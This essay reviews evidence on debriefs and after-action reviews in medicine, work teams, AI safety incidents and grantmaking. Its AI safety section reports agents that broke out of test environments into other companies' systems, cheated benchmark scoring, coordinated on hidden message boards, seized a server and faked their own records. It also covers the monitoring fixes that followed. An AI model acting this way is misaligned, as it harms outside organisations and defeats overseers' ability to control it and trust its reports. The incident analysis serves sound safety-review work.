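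The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from people reflecting on their own work. New international guidelines on resuscitation came out just before the sessions began. Only 35 percent of the trainees surveyed before taking part knew the recommended number of breaths a minute, and 58 percent knew it afterwards. The senior doctors who led the sessions also spent about a third of the time on general discussion and teaching. A hospital that copied the sessions would be combining a debrief with a refresher course, which may be worthwhile.

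In Philadelphia, the share of children who survived without serious new brain damage rose from 29 percent (15 of 52) before the debriefs to 50 percent (21 of 42) during them. At the earlier rate, about 12 of the 42 would have survived in that condition, so the result depends on about nine children. The two groups also differed in ways besides the debriefs. For example, more than half the earlier children were already on drugs to support their circulation when their hearts stopped, compared with 29 percent of the later ones. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but there may have been other differences they did not know about.

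In the British study, neither the coaching defibrillators nor the debriefs improved results compared with the hospital that changed nothing. Yet resuscitation improved across the three hospitals in the second phase, and Couper and colleagues could not explain why. If they had only compared the hospital with debriefs before and after, they could easily have credited the debriefs with the improvement. All three hospitals belonged to the same National Health Service trust, so staff may have carried new habits from one to another, which would hide a real effect. The confidence interval is also wide enough to allow a modest benefit.

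A success at a single hospital prompted the American trial, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's study record, *Improving Outcomes After Pediatric Cardiac Arrest (ICU-RESUS)*. Several of the Philadelphia researchers worked on the trial, which tested their own result and did not reproduce it. In the intervention group, 53.8 percent of children survived with a good neurological outcome, compared with 52.4 percent of those who received usual care. After adjustment, the estimated gain was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 11.4. The trial therefore rules out a benefit as large as Philadelphia's 21 points in these intensive care units, but not a smaller one that would still save lives.

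The units in the trial may have had less to gain, because their results under usual care were already slightly better than Philadelphia's results with debriefs. The debriefs were also only monthly, and the trial did not test them separately from the practice sessions.

Wolfe and colleagues had suggested that the Chicago sessions did not improve survival to discharge because they taught the doctors who had attended one arrest, while other people would attend the next. That was a sensible reason to invite the whole unit, and teams whose members change often should still consider it. But the randomised trial found no evidence that a wider programme saves more patients.

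Debriefs that use recordings probably improve what staff do, though the British study found no improvement. There is no good evidence yet that these debriefs save lives. Earlier research also suggested that debriefs improve performance. *Debriefing to improve outcomes from critical illness* (2013), a systematic review, covered both simulations and real emergencies. Muñoz and colleagues report that 16 of its 22 studies of technical performance favoured debriefs.

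Ordinary hospital debriefs are also weaker than the ones in these studies. *The implementation of cardiac arrest treatment recommendations in English acute NHS trusts* reports a survey of hospital trusts in which 40, or 55 percent, said they held debriefs after cardiac arrests. Most of those trusts had no data on CPR quality for their debriefs. Without it, staff may remember pressing hard and fast but have no way to find out that their compressions were six millimetres too shallow.

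### Design thinking and other alternatives

Debriefs also have to be worth more than other uses of the same time. In *The relative effects of design thinking versus after-action review on team performance*, Chen, Vashdi and colleagues (2025) compared them with a serious rival, design thinking, in a field experiment at a manufacturing company. Design thinking is a problem-solving method in which a team usually studies the people it is working for, defines their problem, comes up with several solutions and tries out rough versions of them. Chen and colleagues used it to develop the teams themselves.

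Over six months, the teams that used design thinking improved more than those that held after-action reviews. This was partly because the design-thinking teams made larger gains in their climate for learning and their transactive memory, which is a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. Chen and colleagues had also predicted a larger advantage for teams whose tasks varied more, but they say only that the results largely supported their model as a whole.

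Chen and colleagues argue that design thinking takes a team through more of the steps of learning from experience each time it does a piece of work. This fits what happened to companies that copied the Army's meeting and left out the follow-up. A team that only talks may not find out whether its idea works, as it would by building and trying something. If Chen and colleagues are right, a review that ends with a test of the proposed fix might close some of the gap with design thinking.

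The experiment is valuable because it compared reviews with another method, using real teams doing real work. It shows which method did better at one company over half a year, which the researchers call the short term. It does not show that reviews are useless. A manager choosing between the methods would also want to know how many hours each one takes. Design thinking probably takes more, especially if the team has to learn it first.

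*The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews*, a doctoral dissertation by Jarrett (2012), compared kinds of debrief among 123 teams of four students fighting in a tank simulator. Some teams held no reviews, some reviewed their missions from memory and some used video recordings. Half the teams worked together in one room, and the other half had members in separate places. The teams that held reviews performed better, felt more cohesive and had more confidence in themselves. Reviewing at a distance worked as well as reviewing face to face, although the two groups reacted differently to the training.

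The video made no difference to any of Jarrett's measures, which goes against the later finding by Keiser and Arthur that objective records help. Both could be right, because four people who have just finished a short mission can remember most of it between them, but they will remember a project that lasted months much less well.

### Who should lead

In the hospital studies, senior doctors ran the sessions or supervised the people who did. In the fire game, the research assistant only had to ask the questions and watch the clock. None of these studies varied only the leader, so they can't show which arrangement is better. Keiser and Arthur's pooled results favoured teams that led their own reviews.

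In *Team learning*, Hebles, Rossel and Yániz studied debriefs by 23 work teams, with 112 members in total, in various industries in Chile. The better debriefs had a facilitator who stated the debrief's purpose and the main performance problem at the start, moved the group through the phases and made sure everyone took part. Debriefs were also better in small teams whose members had different jobs and depended on each other.

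Hebles and colleagues also found that good facilitators balanced questions with persuasion. That seems to contradict the Army's advice, since its observers went wrong by telling soldiers too much. But they link persuasion to getting the team to commit to what it has agreed. A facilitator could reasonably let the group work out the causes, then press it to decide who will make each change and by when. The late-report team, for instance, worked out for itself that nobody had told the writer about the rerun, but it might still have needed someone to insist on a rule about posting changes.

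The study judged debriefs by observing them and counting who spoke, and did not test whether the teams later did better work. A facilitator who shares out speaking time will score well on a participation measure whether or not the team learns more.

Teams without a trained facilitator can use a script. *The impact of a fellow-driven debriefing program after pediatric cardiac arrests* cites evidence that a script makes novices' debriefs after simulations more effective and consistent. A script also makes it easier to rotate the facilitator's role, so that the most senior person does not always ask the questions.

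### Long projects with late results

Some of this evidence comes from conditions fairly close to those of long, uncertain knowledge work. Chen and colleagues followed working teams for six months, DeRue and colleagues studied people as they moved from one kind of experience to another, and the Chilean teams were doing their ordinary jobs. Jarrett's result is encouraging for teams that work remotely.

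The trials with the clearest measurements are the least like research projects. Soldiers on the navigation course went out again within days, and the students replayed the fire within minutes, so they could try out a lesson while they still remembered it. A group that finishes an 18-month study may not start a similar one for years, so the lessons most likely to help it concern things it does every week, such as checking each other's numbers.

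Ellis and Davidi limit their findings to tasks with definite right and wrong answers, but believe they also apply to matters of judgement if people get definite feedback or can tell for themselves whether they succeeded. Much knowledge work doesn't meet that condition. For example, the writers of a policy paper might learn a year later that the ministry ignored it, and argue indefinitely about whether the paper was weak or the minister had changed.

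In the cardiac studies, debriefs that improved chest compressions did not reliably save more patients, even though earlier evidence had linked better compressions to better survival. A research group usually knows much less about which of its habits lead to good work, so its debriefs could easily help it meet all its own targets, such as answering messages faster, without improving its research.

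One advantage of long projects is that a team can hold a review before the result is known. On the navigation course, in the fire game and in the Philadelphia debriefs, people already knew how the episode had ended, and that knowledge affects how they judge their decisions. A team that doesn't yet know the result has to ask whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

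## Debriefs in AI safety projects

Most public AI safety reviews were written after something went badly wrong. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, and many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat its scoring.

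### OpenAI's account of the break-in

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had published a technical post-mortem by 29 July (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

OpenAI produced the report with teams from across the company, outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist the lawyers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. The report reconstructs what the agents did, sometimes to the minute, and sets out changes to security, monitoring, training and incident response. OpenAI made some changes well before publishing it. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

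OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the report, describes clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Software now monitors the written reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models while they train or take tests with tools, and pages staff if it detects something dangerous. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects whoever is paged to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI found that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software would work in a different incident.

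Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on what OpenAI's staff missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents that were meant to be kept apart exchanging notes on an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board there too. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, other responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server hosting the board. They rebuilt the server and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents set up a new message board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

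Different people at OpenAI therefore knew different parts of what had happened. A half-hour debrief on 6 July, with someone from the May team and someone from the June response, might have put those parts together. This is easier to see in hindsight, and whoever called the meeting would have had to know whom to invite. But researchers think debriefs are good at combining partial accounts, and trying one would have taken little effort.

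OpenAI has not settled how much its response was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should have". When it published both, it was still reviewing how staff had detected and responded to those signals.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let in three outsiders: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked as well as what they found. They agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, took no payment, and published on the same day as OpenAI.

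The reviewers looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the agreed scope. The reviewers' report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune (2026), but nobody asked the reviewers to examine why staff had let the tests continue.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. During the first visit they had a selection of about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and reasoned, and later 200 more. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. They wrote up what they had and warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI later estimated that these roughly 280 transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit it provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen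 by a simple search, which raised the share to just over 90 percent. The investigators learned only then that some agents had faked parts of their own records. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less complete account without knowing what was missing.

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave them to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that nobody could have read so much in the time they had.

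OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, so the investigators opened with a statement that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the removals they had marked. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier proposed a more ambitious investigation, which would examine whether particular training runs had caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take weeks or months.

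### Anthropic finds a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July, nine days after the disclosure. In each incident, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

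Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August, while the analysis was still going on. By then Anthropic had paused its external hacking tests, added software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and resumed testing. It had also asked outside organisations that test its less protected models to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task look for other ways to finish it. Anthropic also asked them to tell the model "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access", since a model can disprove the second statement.

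The post also describes changes that the July incidents did not cause. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work months earlier, and most teams had finished by early summer. Crediting the review with every improvement in a post like this would overstate the review's effect.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, corrected the company's first account. A quick search in July had covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it relied on AI agents and missed some runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while preparing material for METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

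METR's terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk teams. They can publish on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. METR has also published a long study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that is separate from its inquiry into the hacking incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

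### Investigations rather than debriefs

By the four-part test for a debrief, all of these reviews are investigations. The METR and Redwood staff were analysing work they had not done, so the people involved were not learning for themselves. The companies certainly wanted to improve, but they were also writing for the public, for customers and for the organisations their models had broken into, which affects what they wrote. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, because they took place in an environment run by another company. This may be accurate, but it also assigns responsibility, and a team that wanted the other company to be candid would not begin by doing that.

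An investigation was the right response to an attack on another company. Hugging Face needed to know what had happened to its systems, and OpenAI could not expect outsiders to trust an account written only by the people involved. But the on-call staff who advised against stopping the June run are probably the best people to explain what they knew and what would have changed their minds. OpenAI could ask them in a separate debrief that produces no published report and doesn't affect their jobs.

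### Blameless post-mortems and reviews of ordinary work

The format of these reports comes partly from software operations. When an online service goes down, the engineers who run it often write a post-mortem containing a timeline, the causes they found, and a list of fixes with an owner for each. Google and Etsy helped to popularise a "blameless" version in the 2010s. Its writers assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask why a reasonable person's mistake could bring the service down. For example, if an engineer deletes the wrong database, they ask why the command did not require confirmation. The engineer who ran the command usually knows the most about what happened, and can help write the account without being blamed. The owner of each fix is still responsible for delivering it.

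OpenAI's report has the timeline and the list of fixes, and it refers to "responders" and "on-call" staff instead of naming individuals. But a post-mortem starts with a failure, so it will not catch a fault that has not yet caused visible trouble. After the incident, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. A team holding an ordinary debrief after an earlier run might have asked why no model could solve them.

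Published accounts of ordinary safety work are much harder to find than accounts of incidents. METR (2026) came close to describing ordinary work in August, when it reported two of its own security problems. In March, attackers stole a key and ran up charges on public models, and in May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believed no sensitive information had been accessed, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. This is a good habit, since a team can learn from a near-miss with less harm than from a break-in. But near-misses are still incidents, and METR was writing for outsiders.

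Anthropic comes closer to a project retrospective when it describes its training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn. In February it discarded three days of one model's training after noticing that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. By spring, staff were producing environments faster than they could check them, so in April they froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. They found problems in over 10 percent of the environments and fixed those before using them again. Some faulty ones still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. The team found a recurring problem, changed its process, checked the result and then changed the process again. Anthropic suspects that this kind of quality control prevented worse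 incidents. To see what happens without it, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than the same model before this training and several models Anthropic had already released. The experiment supports removing faulty environments, but it did not compare training before and after the overhaul, so it can't show how much the overhaul helped.

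### A routine for ordinary projects

A small team could get much of this benefit from a short debrief at the end of each piece of work. The design below is a proposal based on evidence from soldiers, medical staff, students and a few ordinary work teams, but not from AI researchers.

The team should decide in advance what triggers a debrief, so that nobody takes an invitation as an accusation. Sensible triggers are finishing an experiment, delivering an evaluation, and receiving a conference or journal's decision on a paper. The team should debrief after acceptances as well as rejections, given what the Israeli soldiers gained from reviewing their successes. A missed deadline should also trigger a debrief, because the team can still use what it learns on the same project.

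Papers need a slightly different debrief because the decision arrives months later and depends partly on luck. When the team submits a paper, it can spend ten minutes writing down the objections it expects, then compare them with the reviews when they arrive. An objection that the team expected and left unanswered is worth acting on. One raised by a single reviewer may not be worth acting on unless it comes up again with the next paper.

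On the first day of a project, somebody writes down what the team is trying to find out, what it will deliver and when, what result it expects, and what is most likely to go wrong. This takes five or ten minutes. At the debrief, the team can compare the outcome with this record, which was written before hindsight could affect it.

The debrief takes 20 to 30 minutes, happens within a couple of days of the trigger, and includes everyone who did the work. Someone other than the project lead asks the questions, starting with the most junior person. In half an hour, the team might spend five minutes on the plan and the record, ten on why things went as they did, ten on what to change, and five on writing it down. For three people, a half-hour debrief and 15 minutes of preparation take less than two hours of work in total, or under 1 percent of a two-week project.

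Before the debrief, somebody lists no more than ten dated events from the run logs, the code history and the message channel, and puts the list on the screen. Keiser and Arthur's results suggest that objective records help, and people who have worked on something for weeks will not remember the order of events. The project must already have recorded when things happened. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. A language model can draft the list, but somebody should check each entry against the original log, because Wijk and colleagues found errors in their own AI-written analysis.

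The team then chooses one or two changes, each with an owner and a date. A long list would be worse, as the telecoms company found when it added a new check for every problem. The next debrief begins by reviewing those changes, because otherwise the team could identify lessons without acting on them. If a change wasn't made, the team asks what prevented it, and if a change made no difference, the team drops it.

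### An evaluation that took five weeks

Suppose a lead, an engineer and an analyst are testing how well an AI model finds faults in computer programs, for a client who worries that the model is good at this. The team has 200 programs, each with one planted fault, and the model must give the line number of the fault. Software called a grader marks the answers. In a note on the first day, the team promises a report in two weeks and predicts a score of about 50 percent. The report takes five weeks.

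Everyone comes to the debrief believing that a bug in the grader cost them three weeks. The analyst has prepared this list.

| Working day | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The engineer tests the grader on ten answers he wrote himself, and it marks all ten correctly |
| 9 | The first full run ends, and the model scores 31 percent |
| 10 | The report is due. The client asks the team to test a second model, and the lead agrees without setting a new date |
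| 15 | The client provides access to the second model |
| 18 | The analyst, looking for examples to put in the report, finds a correct answer marked wrong |
| 19 | The engineer fixes the grader. The team kept the scores but deleted the answers, so it has to run both models again |
| 25 | The team delivers the report, and the first model's score is now 47 percent |

They change their minds after seeing the list. Even with a perfect grader, the second model would have delayed the report until about day 20. The bug added one week to the delay, mostly because they found it so late.

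The engineer, who is facilitating, asks the analyst why nobody found the bug earlier. She says the plan did not include reading transcripts, and she opened them only to find examples. The engineer explains that he typed his test answers as bare numbers, such as "40", but the model often wrote "line 40", which the grader rejected. The analyst then asks why nobody questioned a score of 31 percent when they had predicted 50. The lead admits that he was relieved and had no urge to check the score, because the client was hoping for a low one. None of them had noticed this before. It is probably the most useful thing they learn, because making a risky model look weak is worse than delivering an evaluation late.

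The engineer suggests buying better grading software, and the lead suggests that everybody be more careful. They reject the software because it might have the same bug, and they reject being more careful because nobody could check whether people were. They agree on two changes. Before each full run, the analyst will read ten answers that the grader marked wrong in a small trial run. Whenever a client asks for more work, the lead will reply the same day with a new delivery date. They also want the analyst to keep reading transcripts, which went well, and the first change moves this to the start.

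They can estimate whether ten answers is enough. In the first run, the grader marked 138 answers wrong, and 32 of those were right. Ten answers picked at random from the 138 would include at least one of the 32 about 94 percent of the time. This is better than picking from all 200 answers, where the chance would be about 83 percent. But if the bug had affected only 7 of the 138, ten answers would have caught it about 40 percent of the time. The check will find common bugs but miss many rare ones, and it cannot catch a bug that marks wrong answers right.

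Two months later, they finish another evaluation and begin the debrief by reviewing the two changes. The analyst read her ten answers and found a different bug on day 5. When the client asked for extra work, the lead sent a new date, and the client decided it didn't need the work. One project can't prove that either change works, since this evaluation may have been easier, but the results are reason enough to keep both.

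### When there is no standard

A tank platoon can check its performance against a published list of steps, but researchers often can't say beforehand what good work would look like because they don't yet know how the experiment will go. A team that treats every departure from its plan as a mistake may learn to plan only low-risk projects or to inflate its estimates.

This is a serious objection, but parts of research do have standards. Graders should mark answers correctly, a colleague should be able to rerun the code, and a client should know when the report is coming. Most of the lessons in the example are of this kind, and they come up again in later projects on any topic. For the less predictable parts, the team can treat its first-day note as a set of predictions. The score of 31 percent instead of the predicted 50 was a reason to check the grader more closely, and a score of 70 would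 have been an equally good reason. Sometimes the result will be right and the prediction wrong, and then the team has learned something about the model.

A team can also set a standard from its own history by comparing how long its past projects took with how long it planned for them. If, after ten projects, the typical one has taken 1.8 times as long as planned, then a project that takes 1.5 times as long did fairly well, and the next plan should allow for the usual overrun. Ten projects is a small sample, but estimates based on it are better than estimates made without any record.

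Judging whether a project was worth doing is much harder. The team in the example could find every bug on the first day and still have measured something nobody needed to know. The people who chose the question are not the best judges of this, and the answer may not be clear for years. A team could ask its clients six months later whether and how they used the report, or ask an outside researcher to read its last few projects together. Without such a check, a team that debriefs faithfully may keep getting better at running evaluations that make no difference.

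## Debriefs of grant rounds

In a grant round, a fund invites applications, a few people read and score them, and the group decides which to fund. The decisions take weeks, and the results appear years later. In March 2025, after a decade of grantmaking, the chief executive of the large funder Open Philanthropy wrote that the early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November (Klemin, *Monthly Newsletter*, 2025), and Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* lists the post.

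Even when a grant is followed by a clear result, the fund may not have caused it. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to four groups that campaigned against battery cages for hens, and over 200 American companies pledged to stop buying eggs from caged birds. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, counts this as impact, but adds that much or all of it may have been inevitable once the first companies had pledged, which they did before the money arrived. Funds know even less about the applicants they reject. If a rejected applicant finds money elsewhere and does excellent work, the fund made a mistake that it won't learn about unless someone checks.

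Grantmakers could split the debrief in two. A process review, within days of the round, would cover how the group decided. An outcome review, one to two years later, would cover what became of the money. This is a proposal, because none of the trials in the earlier sections involved grantmakers.

### How the group decided

The process review can follow the meeting format in the previous section. The group asks how long the applications took, where the reviewers disagreed, what information arrived late, and who changed whose mind. Reviewers may forget that they once held a different view, so each should score every application before seeing anyone else's score, and again after the discussion.

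Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe read 150 applications and funded the 30 with an average score of at least 7 out of 10. They discussed these two applications on the same afternoon.

| Application | Scores before discussion (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Scores after discussion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer school | 9, 5, 5 (average 6.3) | 9, 8, 7 (average 8.0) | Funded |
| Software for testing models | 4, 8, 7 (average 6.3) | 4, 5, 5 (average 4.7) | Rejected |

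The two applications started level, and Ana's view settled both. Ben says she had visited the summer school the year before and told them things that weren't in the application, so her influence there may have been reasonable. But neither he nor Chloe can name the argument that turned them against the software application. Ana had spoken first and sounded sure. They agree that from now on the reviewer whose score is furthest from the others will speak last, and that anyone who moves a score by two points or more will write down why. They also look at the software application again, since the rejection is only a few days old and they can still reverse it.

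According to the time log, each reviewer spent 20 minutes per application, and the round took 150 hours. Reviewers spent 90 of those hours on 90 applications that all three scored below 4. If the third reviewer skips applications that the first two both score below 4, the next round will take about 30 hours less.

An early round of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would have given such a meeting plenty to discuss. The fund made small grants to early-stage projects, in recent years mostly on risks from AI. According to its account of the round, *April 2019* (2019), the managers had taken applications for about a month when they received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They reopened the call for two weeks and eventually gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. A process review could have asked whether the extra two weeks brought better applications or just more of them, and whether the managers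 lowered their standards because they had more to spend. The managers combined independent votes with discussion until they reached consensus, so they could also have compared the votes with the final list of grants.

Some methods of allocating money produce this record automatically. *Closing the LTFF* describes one, the S-Process. Each evaluator ranks the projects, so nobody has to reconstruct afterwards what they thought, and each funder chooses which evaluators to defer to and by how much.

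Other funders are moving towards fewer readers. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. They say they are moving quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and if they are right, slow decisions do harm. But when only two people examine a grant beforehand, others have more reason to review it afterwards. A funder that makes grants continuously could debrief each month's decisions as a round.

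Reviewers don't know how much work the process caused applicants, but applicants can tell them. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and funds cost-effective programmes, mostly in global health, emailed 39 charities to ask how much time they had spent on its process and whether it seemed reasonable, and 12 replied (GiveWell, 2011).

### Why one round's results show so little

If a fifth of a fund's grants succeed in the long run, however the fund defines success, a round of 30 grants will have 30 × 0.2 = 6 successes on average. The standard deviation is the square root of 30 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 2.2. Roughly one round in four will have fewer than 4 successes or more than 8 purely by chance.

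Suppose the fund adopts a better scoring form that raises its true success rate from 20 to 25 percent, producing a quarter more successes for the same money. If it ran one round with each form, the old form would still do at least as well as the new one more than a third of the time.

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of grants it would need under each form:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

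The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the fund an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The gap between the rates is squared, so if it were half as big, the fund would need about four times as many grants.

At 30 grants per round, that is 36 rounds with each form. The LTFF made a little over 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which is too few to test even one form. GiveWell (2026) approved 131 grants in its 2025 grantmaking year, its highest number so far, and would need over eight years with each form. A fund could detect a jump from 20 to 50 percent with about 36 grants on each side, but a scoring form is unlikely to produce a difference that large.

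Counting successes also treats them as equal, which they rarely are. The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the LTFF at EA Funds, expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. Two rounds with six successes each could then differ tenfold in value, and a fund might make excellent decisions for several rounds without a home run.

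### Judging a decision by its result

Grantmakers will draw lessons even from a handful of results, and psychologists have found that people do this badly. One example is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out even when the result gives no new information about whether the decision was sensible.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. The students rated the thinking behind each one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that will relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8 percent of patients die from it. The same students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across seven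 pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average.

The study had only twenty students, and many of them remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, showed each participant only one version and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

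According to Baron and Hershey, a bad result is a reasonable clue that something was wrong with a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Reviewers don't need that clue if the grant file sets out the reasons, the doubts and the estimated chance of success. Results also teach people the odds over a run of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually shows how many are red. The arithmetic above shows how many grants a fund would need to learn the odds this way.

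So a fund should write these things down before it knows the result, as a project team does in its first-day note. That limits hindsight bias but does not remove outcome bias. The students had all the information the physician had, including the 8 percent figure, and still rated him lower when the patient died. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against the decision. A grantmaker who rereads the file of a failed project will likewise notice the one line about the applicant's lack of management experience.

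A stronger safeguard is to give the file to someone who doesn't know how the project turned out and ask whether they would have funded it. That person may be hard to find in a field as small as AI safety. The process review avoids this problem because nobody knows the results yet.

### Scoring predictions

A fund can get more evidence from each grant by attaching predictions to it. Open Philanthropy began doing this in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. An investigator might, for instance, give a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Each write-up contains roughly three to eight predictions, so a round of 30 grants might yield 150 results instead of 30, about three-quarters of them within three years. Predictions about the same grant tend to fail together, so these 150 results provide less evidence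 than 150 independent ones would.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked the predictions that staff had made. By March 2022 there were 2,850, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had been scored true or false. Staff were reasonably well calibrated, which means that about 30 percent of the events they called 30 percent likely happened. The exception was predictions of over 90 percent. Slightly more than half of these came true, although only eight had been scored.

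Open Philanthropy's staff had a less impressive Brier score, 0.217. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gets 0.25. The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but they were not much good at telling which milestones grantees would hit. Prieto points out that they typically made these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and isn't sure that spending longer would be worth it. The same person usually made and scored each prediction, which leaves room for generous marking. Another 487 predictions were due but unscored, many because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal to score them.

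GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Staff were slightly too optimistic about things they thought likely and too pessimistic about things they thought unlikely. They also found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts could not be resolved because they depended on GiveWell analyses that nobody had yet done. In January 2022, for example, staff gave a 60 percent chance that their estimate of a chlorine-dispenser programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then they had too little new data to update the estimate. A fund with few staff should prefer predictions that take a minute to check, such as whether the grantee has published the report.

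### What funders found when they looked back

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them. He worked alone from brief internet searches, aiming for most of the value in a fifth of the time. He left out five more grants because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of the money |
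|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations. If all six unknown grants had gone well, the figure would be 74 percent. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants. He at first took silence as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some grants he learned that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also had to infer expectations from the published reasons for the grants, which he sometimes found opaque. His most useful observation is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better. A fund could look for this pattern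 in its own files, but if it relied on the pattern too strictly, it would stop funding beginners.

Open Philanthropy had the staff to do more but decided against it. Davis explains that it first planned to review each grant in depth and publish the results, but found that it learned little from this. It was making long-shot bets, so most failures gave it no information about its judgement. Staff instead held informal calls with grantees about every six months. They separated "updates", which change their expectations for a grant, from "lessons", which change how they give. If a grant with a 50 percent chance of success fails, that is an update and usually not a lesson.

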